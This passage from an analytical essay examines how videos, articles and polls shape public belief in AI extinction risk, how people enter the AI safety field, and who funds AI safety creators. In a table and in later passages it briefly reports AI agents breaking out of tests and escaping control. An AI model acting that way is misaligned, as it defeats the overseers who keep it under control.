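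One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. It had the same introduction as the rest, which called it an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Only two arguments did worse at raising estimates, yet participants found it the third most compelling. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Some of these participants had presumably not read closely, or were answering more or less at random.

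The answer format also affected the results. People changed their estimates more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, and they gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and since the average participant had started at 24%, some may have moved towards the experts' number. AI Impacts rightly called the polls "small and scrappy", but they show how much of a measured change in opinion can come from the questionnaire itself.

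Two studies assigned people at random to different materials. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result.

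In randomised experiments, people who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as modestly more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A quarter of a point is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5. That is similar to the Observatory's 6.8 points out of 100, though the Observatory's figure is for a different question, asked after a whole article or video.

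The other study came from an Oxford master's student who posts on the EA Forum as Johanna. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk at 7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

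Only one article represented each emotion, so another difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Neither study used videos or measured whether the change lasted. In Field's survey of AI experts, randomly assigned readings had no clear effect.

### Is the public becoming more aware?

Public opinion may have shifted regardless of the experimental results. But trends are hard to follow because most surveys of opinion on AI cover only one point in time, as Our World in Data points out. The Observatory is one of the few organisations to have repeated a question about extinction. It asks American adults on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they only say "technology".

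Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of all five rounds. The table sets them beside some of what happened in between:

| Round | Named AI | Some events since the round before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | (ChatGPT had just come out) |
| April 2023 | 12% | Millions of people try ChatGPT |
| April 2024 | 15% | AI company heads sign a statement on extinction; Britain hosts a summit on AI safety |
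| December 2025 | 24% | News of suicides linked to chatbots; the "AI 2027" video; Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | AI agents break out of tests; researchers at AI companies issue public warnings |

With about 300 people in each round, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% is probably too large for that. Barten calls the method rough and says that some participants don't take the questions seriously, so he puts little weight on the 34% figure and more on the direction of the change.

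The sample may exaggerate the national trend. As a commenter on Barten's 2023 summary pointed out, people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than Americans overall, and 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If awareness followed the same pattern, a sample with too many liberals would show a steeper rise than the country as a whole.

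Larger polls have not shown a steady climb either. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024, that share had fallen to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 people, reported by MarketingProfs. Miles's videos stayed online between the two polls, and viewers continued to find them.

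The most recent polls got very different results, largely because they asked different questions. The table below draws on a poll for Yahoo News described in *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), and on polls in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
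|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

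The poll results fell by half between October and June and then nearly tripled by September because the questions differed, not because Americans' level of worry changed that much. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, and it is easier to agree that AI "could potentially" do something than that it will. Headlines add to the confusion. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), probably about the same poll, used "fear" in its headline instead of "risk".

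Survey answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction and weighted their answers to match the population. AI was named by 9%, climate change by 58%, and nuclear or similar weapons by 42%. The year before, 17% of Britons picked AI when YouGov gave them a list. People may find the idea plausible only once it is mentioned, or they may have thought of it but felt embarrassed to write it down.

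### Why videos can't take all the credit

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a rise of ten percentage points, like the one in 2026, would mean about 27 million people. The "AI 2027" video had 10 million views by March 2026. If every view came from a different American adult, and 40% of them (the average in the Observatory's first study) put AI on their list as a result, the video would have added 4 million people, or 1.5 points. At the lasting rate of 22%, it would have added 0.8 points. The true figure must be lower, because some viewers live abroad, some watched twice and many left early.

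This leaves out indirect effects. Viewers talk to their friends, and a video may influence journalists or politicians who then reach many more people. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

News coverage reaches many more people. After six years of tracking in Britain, YouGov (2023) found a ten-point jump in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. It tied the jump to headlines about the extinction statement that AI company heads had signed. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Days later a safety researcher at one of the leading companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian carried the story. Quinnipiac's poll came out at the end of that month. Barten himself credits the latest rise in awareness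 to faster AI progress, what he calls the "rogue AI summer", and the media attention it received.

People's own experience of AI also shapes what they believe about it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. YouGov (2026) reports that the share who think computers are more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022. Someone who has watched a chatbot do their job in a minute needs less persuasion that AI could become powerful, whatever they think of the paperclip maximizer thought experiment.

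Concern about AI in general, and about job losses in particular, has also risen, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Videos about extinction are unlikely to have caused all of this. To measure their effect, researchers would have to offer one to a random half of a large sample, then ask both halves about extinction some months later.

### Extinction, or jobs and children?

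People who want the public to take AI seriously disagree about which danger to mention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss the harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

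Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms like bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim and found no consistent evidence for it. In the second experiment, people who had seen extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction and didn't recur in the third. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". Critics also worry about where governments and funders direct their money, but the experiments can't test this because they measured attention only within a single survey.

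Another objection to talk of extinction is that it fails to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They offer three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death, and may reject the message along with the reminder. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like "AI 2027" feels unrealistic to them. And they respond best to things they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

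Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it suggests that their third reason could weaken with time. When they wrote, in November 2025, most people had no real incident of AI escaping control to picture, but by the following autumn news outlets had reported several.

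In October 2025, they also tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Every participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

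This kind of test forces people to rank the messages, so someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have to call one in each set the least compelling. Last place therefore doesn't mean that the extinction messages had no effect. With three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also give a whole theme a low score. This seems to have happened to mental health, where a single line about AI as a therapist lowered the average. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a politician. In focus groups, the researchers found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

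Johanna's experiment bears more directly on what people would support. Her three articles all dealt with catastrophe, and readers of each were more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI than the control group was. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that people shut out such messages. The hopeful article raised support for the agency at least as much as the frightening one, apparently because it persuaded readers that regulation could work. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article. But none of her groups read about jobs or children, so the experiment doesn't show whether articles on those topics would have raised support more.

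AI Impacts' tests of different arguments give some support to explaining AI risk in familiar terms. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast, raised estimates of AI risk more than arguments about AI as a new species or a rival agent. Similarly, Quinnipiac's poll found that 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so by themselves.

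Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows some people a message about extinction and others a message about jobs, then counts how many in each group act, which would settle the matter. Hoes and Gilardi came close, with groups for both existential and present harms and a question about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but in their article they analysed only whether concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other.

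Believing that AI is likely to cause extinction doesn't guarantee action. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't give it that priority. Trippenbach and colleagues would say this supports their argument. Voters worried about jobs may care more, but they may also want different laws, such as retraining schemes that do nothing to keep AI systems under control. Barten made a similar distinction in December 2025, when he judged that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

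Campaigners may not need that majority for some policies. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed the companies down, more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival.

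## How many people entered the field through these channels?

Plenty of people worry about AI after watching a video, but only a few change jobs, and nobody has counted them. The largest surveys asked people where they first heard of effective altruism, a separate movement that many AI safety recruits come from. Some training programmes also ask applicants how they found the course, and several people have guessed how many newcomers Robert Miles brought in.

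### Where people first heard of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, which polled British adults about extinction, also surveys people involved in effective altruism every year or two. In 2018, 2,593 of them answered the question "How did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" by picking one source from a list. Personal contacts, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours led, according to Rethink Priorities' *How do people get involved in EA?* The table gives the shares for two of them in later rounds, including Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and the round that Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, wrote up:

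| Survey | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | 9.6% |
| 2020 | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| 2022 | 22.6% | 13.5% |
| 2024 | 17.9% | 15.8% |

LessWrong's share fell from 39% in 2014 to 12% in 2018. In 2024 it was 7.7% among men and 3.6% among women. But the forum may still have sent at least as many people as before. If it had brought in 100 newcomers every year while the yearly total grew from 250 to 2,000, its share would have dropped from 40% to 5%. Similarly, the share for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, shrank while the number of people who named it stayed about the same.

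Podcasts accounted for 15.2% of the people who got involved in 2020, and 59% of those who gave details named Sam Harris. That year Harris interviewed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and publicly pledged to donate part of his income. One popular host can evidently bring in a lot of people at once, but nobody knows how many of them went on to work on AI.

Few survey respondents mentioned YouTube. In 2020, 167 people chose "Other" and typed in a source, and 17 of them mentioned YouTube. Nine of those named two French channels, Monsieur Phi and Science4All, and two named a Polish one. Even if the other six all meant Miles, they would be 0.3% of the 1,912 people who answered the question. In 2024, 2% of men and 0.4% of women said they had first heard of effective altruism from a video other than a TED talk.

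These figures are weak evidence about the influence of explainer videos, because the question was about effective altruism, not alignment. A student might have watched the stamp collector video in 2015, kept reading about AI, and first heard of effective altruism at a university club in 2019. That student would truthfully answer "local group", and Miles's video would not be counted. Someone who works on alignment but has no connection to effective altruism probably wouldn't take the survey at all.

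In a comment on Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, one of the researchers reported that 26% of respondents who favoured work on AI had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. People who first heard of it through LessWrong were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as respondents overall to favour AI work. For example, if 30% of all respondents favoured AI work, 65% of the LessWrong group would have.

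LessWrong may have persuaded them, but people who already cared about AI were more likely to spend time on a forum that discussed it constantly. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

The way people reach the survey can also inflate a source's share. In 2020, a quarter of respondents arrived through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to around 8%. That figure is too low, since people who first heard of effective altruism from the charity are more likely to read its emails. The true share is probably between the two. The same exclusion in 2024 lowered the share from 15.8% to 11.5%. 80,000 Hours cited the 2024 survey in a review of its own work as a sign of its continuing influence.

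### How promising recruits got started

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, surveyed a smaller and more relevant group. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, invited people who seemed likely to do especially valuable work on the long-term future, including work on AI safety. The grantmaker's staff or advisers already knew most of them. The survey question also covered related ideas, such as Bostrom's arguments about existential risk, so people who entered through alignment could say so.

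The 217 respondents answered in their own words, and Rose sorted the answers. In 79 cases, or 36%, the first exposure involved somebody the respondent knew, but Rose thought that person was central in only about a quarter of all cases. If a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the respondent loved it and ended up on LessWrong, Rose credited the story, not the friend. Rose admitted that this rule might be "ill-advised and inconsistent". Another researcher could reasonably have credited friends in a share of cases ten percentage points higher.

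About 15% of respondents got more than one label because they couldn't say which source came first or had come across several independently at about the same time. Only about 2% mentioned a podcast.

The dates are a bigger problem for judging the influence of videos. Half of the respondents had first heard of these ideas by about 2015, the year of the stamp collector video and two years before Miles started his own channel, so most of them couldn't have started with the explainers that followed. On average, respondents first heard of the ideas at 21 and thought 16 would have been the best age to do so. A video can reach a 16-year-old who has no university club to join, so later recruits may have started differently.

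Rose also asked what had most increased the good that respondents expected to do. On one measure, Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* gives organisations roughly 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people 30%, books, blog posts and similar material half that at 15%, and groups and discussion platforms 10%. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings were among the most influential items, with LessWrong slightly less influential.

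Almost everyone in the survey had stayed in the field. Even so, respondents had more complaints about LessWrong and sources connected with its style of thinking than about other sources. Anyone who found the forum so unpleasant that they gave up on the subject wouldn't have been invited to take part.

### What applicants tell training programmes

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety, and applicants have already taken a step towards the field. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that about 60% of the participants accepted to one of its alignment courses found it through a recommendation. The wider effective altruism community accounted for 20% of accepted participants, other referrals for 20%, 80,000 Hours for 15%, and Miles, Rational Animations and three training or research organisations together for the remaining 5%. Another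 8% came from search engines.

So the two video makers sent at most one in twenty of the accepted participants. But BlueDot asked where people heard about the course, not where they heard about alignment. Someone who had watched Miles for five years and then heard about the course from a colleague would count as a referral.

BlueDot also compared what happened to applicants from different sources:

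| Source | Accepted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% produced a high-quality project |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% produced a high-quality project |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 45% missed at most one session; 9% dropped out |
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | 33% missed at most one session; 33% dropped out |

BlueDot turned down many of the applicants who came through Rational Animations, but those it accepted were unusually committed. Across the whole course, 30% of participants missed at most one session and 17% dropped out. A cartoon with a large audience might produce this pattern because it reaches many people with a passing interest and a few who are serious. However, the number of people from any one source was probably small, so one or two could change the percentages.

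The acceptance rates also reflect more than talent. Jones thought BlueDot might favour people from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong because they already described the problem much as BlueDot did. Someone who had learned about alignment only from videos could be just as able but write an application that sounded vague.

Even a simple answer about how someone found a course can be hard to interpret. Many applicants to BlueDot wrote only "LinkedIn", so BlueDot asked 125 who had applied within the previous three months what they meant. Jones (2024) reports in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* that 51 replied. Of these, 26 had seen someone's post, 15 had seen an advert, 6 had found the course in some other way and 4 couldn't remember.

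BlueDot concluded that its advertising had brought in at least 32% of the applicants (15 of the 47 who replied and could remember). If none of the other 78 had seen an advert, the share would be only 12%. The respondents were recalling something from the past few months, whereas a researcher asked about first exposure may have to think back ten years.

No major programme seems to have published a newer breakdown of this kind. MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, has said it finds applicants mainly through word of mouth, Slack groups, job boards, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Nearly all of these reach people who already know the field. A video may have introduced some of them to it years earlier, but the list doesn't include how applicants first heard of the field.

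MATS has since tried to reach a wider audience. It sponsored the podcast The Cognitive Revolution to publicise its summer 2026 programme, and the host said in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS had 446 alumni. The number of applicants who came from the podcast isn't public.

By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had cut its spending on YouTube sponsorships and online adverts after an internal analysis of their effects, while starting its own video programme. The cut is not much evidence against explainer videos, because a sponsorship usually buys a short mention in somebody else's video. The new programme isn't evidence that explainer videos recruit people.

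### How many did Robert Miles bring in?

The highest figure comes from Oliver Habryka, who wrote for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020 that he wouldn't be surprised if Miles's channel accounted for more than 15% of the previous year's newcomers to alignment. This is weaker than an estimate of 15%, since he may have thought a lower figure more likely. He also said he was very uncertain how much engagement the channel's views represented.

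The guess was about people who discovered alignment, most of whom never work on it. If 15% of newcomers came from YouTube but were half as likely as other newcomers to take a job in the field, they would make up about 8% of recruits. If they were twice as likely, they would make up about 26%. Habryka had some reason to expect the higher figure, because Miles presents alignment as an unsolved technical problem and speaks mainly to a technical audience, which includes the people most able to work on it.

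In early 2021 a nonprofit called AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in AI safety and shared the link as widely as it could. The organiser later estimated, in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience. This was a guess based on when the responses arrived. Presumably many came in soon after Miles shared the link.

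That shows Miles could get his viewers to act, which view counts can't measure, but it doesn't mean that half the people interested in AI safety discovered it through him. A link sent to a large audience draws many answers from that audience, and some of those viewers may have first learned about the subject from Bostrom's book.

The same organiser remembered that a substantial fraction of respondents had asked for help that already existed. She couldn't recall the exact figure but put it between 20% and 70%. Miles had worried in 2021 that his viewers had nowhere to go next, but apparently some people didn't know what was already available. This is another reason a large audience might produce few researchers.

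The 2025 poll for *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* is the only evidence here about actual jobs. Of the roughly 50 people who all named Miles first, three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. The post itself makes the more cautious claim that a few people had careers in the field "at least partially" due to him. It uses these conversations to justify giving Miles's audience extra weight when comparing channels.

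Three out of 50 is 6%, but that isn't an estimate for the field, because the author didn't choose the 50 people at random and the three seem to have volunteered the information. The number might have been higher if the author had asked everyone. Still, the count shows that Miles has brought in at least a few people by their own account, which the other two guesses do not show.

### What persuades a likely recruit?

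Machine learning researchers already have many of the skills the field needs. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 of them about AI risk, also studied which introductory materials such researchers found compelling. According to Field, they preferred materials aimed at a machine learning audience, which tended to be by other machine learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical.

If that holds for video, a careful explanation of one technical problem should suit them better than a story about the end of the world. Miles's series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* takes the first approach. The "AI 2027" video reached a much larger audience, but it may have been less convincing to the few viewers who could start doing research within a month.

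Researchers can like a text without coming close to changing jobs because of it. They may prefer writing that resembles what they read at work. A philosophical argument might also appeal to fewer people but influence some of them much more. Yudkowsky's essays convinced Miles, though they are very different from machine learning papers.

Other conversations with researchers gave results similar to Gates's. Marius Hobbhahn talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and recommended explaining the problem without trying to convert anyone, taking criticism seriously, and sending people papers that their own field had already accepted. Hobbhahn found that less experienced academics were more sympathetic, and a separate analysis of a 2022 survey by AI Impacts also found that researchers with no more than five years' experience tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. This is encouraging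 for anyone making videos for students, although becoming sympathetic is much easier than changing careers.

### Would they have come anyway?

Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course "because they're already interested in the topic", so nobody can tell which of their later steps resulted from the course. Videos have the same problem, because YouTube recommends alignment videos to people who are likely to watch them, and many of those people would have soon come across the subject anyway.

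Relying on people's memories makes the number harder to estimate. When a researcher asked LessWrong users where they had first heard of AI safety, one objected that there had been no such moment because they had learned about it gradually. Miles suspects that people credit a book when they got the idea from a video. Another group surveyed 70 people about what had made them worry about AI, but offered to share the results only privately.

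More than one thing usually leads a person into the field. In 2020, people in the effective altruism survey named an average of 3.3 things that had been important in getting them involved. If a friend, a video and a forum were all necessary to recruit someone, it would be correct to credit each of them, but adding up the credits would count that person three times.

People who have left are missing as well. Suppose videos and university groups each brought in 100 people in 2018, and that by 2026 only 20 of the video viewers remain, compared with 60 of the group members. A survey in 2026 would make the groups look three times as good at introducing people, when they had really been better at keeping them. (These numbers are invented, but Sleegers and Moss give the same warning about comparing people who joined in different years.)

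An invented example shows how far a first-exposure figure can be from the counterfactual effect. Suppose 1,000 people start work in the AI safety field, and 15% of them first heard of alignment in a video:

| | People |
|---|---|
| First heard of alignment in a video | 150 |
| Would have found the subject elsewhere and joined anyway | −90 |
| Joined because of the video | 60 |
| Took a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled | −40 |
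| Added to the field by the video | 20 |

The net effect of videos is 2% of the 1,000 recruits, or 20 people. This is f × (1 − a) × (1 − r), where f is the share of recruits who first heard of alignment in a video, a is the share of those who would have joined anyway, and r is the share of the rest whom employers could have replaced. Here that is 0.15 × 0.4 × ⅓ = 0.02.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) argues that a training programme doesn't enlarge the field if its graduate would have entered anyway, or if the employer would have found somebody just as good. The same reasoning applies to people who entered through videos and forums. The post also cites an estimate that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field was short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. If so, employers could easily replace many junior recruits, and a video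 that persuaded one experienced manager might do more for the field than one that persuaded ten students.

But the true effect could also be larger than 20. Perhaps another 45 people first heard of alignment from a friend, dismissed it, and joined only after a video explained it properly. None of them would name a video as their first exposure. If employers could have replaced two-thirds of them too, that adds 15. On the other hand, a sensational video might put off someone who would have made a good researcher, and surveys of the field would miss that person.

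A video can also help the field by bringing people in sooner. If a video brought the 90 people who would have joined anyway into the field six months earlier, the field could gain up to 45 years of work. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, defended its programme in a similar way in his reply to the 2026 post. He said its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have got there.

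Training programmes haven't solved this problem either, even though they know their participants' names and later jobs, which YouTube channels mostly don't know about their viewers. The 2026 post examined 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

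MATS did better than most by asking alumni what would have happened without the programme. Of the 46% who responded, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, though "possibly" can cover a wide range of likelihoods. One graduate said both that the programme had sped up an outcome by more than six months and that the outcome might never have happened without it. Alumni can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and those who have just had a free fellowship may overstate its effects.

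MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without pay. People that motivated may well have entered the field anyway. Similarly, when BlueDot looked up a few applicants it had rejected, some seemed to be getting into AI safety without the course.

### A study that would settle it

A training programme may be able to estimate its effect from admissions records it already has. Suppose it scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. Applicants with 69 are probably about as able and as keen as those with 71, but only those with 71 took part. If 50% of the people just above the line work in AI safety eighteen months later, and 35% of those just below it do, the programme probably raised the chance of working in the field by about 15 percentage points. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The 2026 post proposes it for AI safety programmes,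 using public records of jobs and papers instead of graduates' opinions of the course.

Each programme has few applicants near the admission cutoff, so several programmes would have to combine their data. They would also need permission to use old applications for research, or another sound legal basis. As a rougher alternative, one commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now.

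Even a perfect study of this kind would measure the effect of the course, not of the video that first interested the applicant. YouTube channels don't reject viewers, so researchers can't compare people on either side of an admissions cutoff. They would have to assign people to comparison groups at random.

A researcher could recruit 20,000 computer science students who agree to be followed for a few years, and randomly assign half to watch a good video explaining AI alignment and half to watch an equally good video about something else in computing. The researcher would then count how many in each group applied to an AI safety course and how many ended up working in the field.

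The study has to be large because so few people apply. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 50 of the 10,000 students in the comparison group apply to a course, and 75 of those who saw the alignment video do. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11, so a difference of 25 would be fairly convincing. With only 2,000 students split between the two groups, the researcher would expect about 5 applicants in one group and 7 or 8 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jobs are rarer than applications, so detecting an effect on jobs would require an even larger sample or a much more persuasive video.

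The researcher should also ask every applicant where they first heard of alignment. If 40 of the 75 applicants named the video but it had produced only 25 extra applications, first-exposure answers would overstate its effect by 60%. Other researchers could then use that result, with some caution, to lower the estimates from existing surveys.

Kidd objected to choosing MATS participants at random because MATS would have to accept some weaker researchers when there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities. That objection is reasonable for a programme with limited places, but it hardly applies to a video, which the comparison group can watch as soon as the study ends.

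A much easier improvement would be for BlueDot and MATS to ask on their application forms where people first heard of AI safety, separately from where they heard of the programme, and publish the answers for both accepted and rejected applicants. This wouldn't show who would have entered the field anyway, but it would at least count people who discovered AI safety through Miles's videos and applied years later because a colleague sent them a link.

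## Who pays for the videos, and what does the money buy?

Funders have to choose which videos to pay for long before anyone can tell whether viewers joined the field. Most AI safety channels depend on donations because they earn too little from advertising and sponsors to cover their costs. Miles got by for years on savings, viewers' donations and small grants. More recently, charities have paid for animation studios, video teams and training for new creators, and allies of the AI industry have started paying creators too.

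### Grants to Miles and Rational Animations

Miles paid for his first videos himself and began asking for money in about 2018. In early 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a grant of $39,000, and EA Funds, which runs the fund, published parts of his application. He wrote that he wanted to tell technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field, full of fascinating open problems, and that it was hiring. He also wanted to give researchers something to share other than "technical documents that people won't read". Making the videos would force him to study the papers, and he hoped to become a researcher himself.

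Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, knew of nobody else in the field who had put serious effort into getting better at video. He liked that Miles presented alignment as a problem in computer science and kept party politics out of it. Miles also talked to researchers at places such as DeepMind about which ideas needed better explanations, and didn't sacrifice accuracy for views. The grant was about 4% of what the fund recommended in that round, and $11,000 more than it recommended for giving copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to young people at mathematics olympiads.

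In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles another $60,000. This time Habryka put "at least a 5% probability" on the field's growth being bad at that point. Rapid growth might make researchers harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas, or bring in too many people without the background to contribute. If the other 95% was a chance of doing good, the harm would have to be 19 times as large as the benefit to cancel it out, but Habryka didn't estimate the size of either. He said he trusted Miles to change course if outreach turned out to be harmful, a judgment that is easier to make about one person than about dozens of new creators.

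Rational Animations has confirmed that it received $4,395,132 in grants, nearly 15 times the roughly $300,000 that Miles thinks he has received. The total includes about $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried backed.

### Fellowships and sponsored episodes

The Frame Fellowship, which trains people to make videos and posts about AI safety, held its first course in San Francisco from January to March 2026. According to its advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, it paid fellows a stipend and covered their flights, housing, meals and production costs. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and one had previously made videos about romance novels. During the eight-week course, 60% of what they made had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe, according to *Inside a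 growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a spring 2026 report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

In *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, Akshyae Singh (2026), who co-founded the fellowship, counts its first course as a success. Singh reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Afterwards 60% of the fellows got funding, contracts or partnerships, several of them from AI safety groups. This shows that people in the field liked their work, but it is little evidence of what viewers learned. Singh doesn't give the cost of the course, so readers can't calculate the views per dollar. A second group, of 14 creators, was due to start in August 2026, according to *Meet the Fellows*, the fellowship's announcement.

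Other groups pay creators directly. By April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel. The episode drew 1.8 million views, while the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 in total in 2025 and 2026.

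Green doesn't share his sponsor's main fear. In a statement about the paid work, he said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but wanted his viewers to hear a range of views. He had also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype.

### Who tells the viewer?

The fund's reasons for giving Miles a grant are online, but viewers are less likely to find out about a private deal with a creator. In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video that someone had offered her money to tell viewers that AI would kill them. According to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an essay republished by a Chinese business site, the offer came from a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client and had already written the script and chosen the papers she should cite. She refused, and her account doesn't identify the client. She also said that people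 were buying optimistic videos about AI.

More evidence is available about the optimistic side. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported the launch of Build American AI, a group planning a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. The group grew out of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry.

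*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by Model Republic, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Their links passed through a tracking address that the investigator traced to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks or sign-ups. Most of the articles defended the industry's interests or attacked rival companies as "woke", and only three urged caution about AI. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI.

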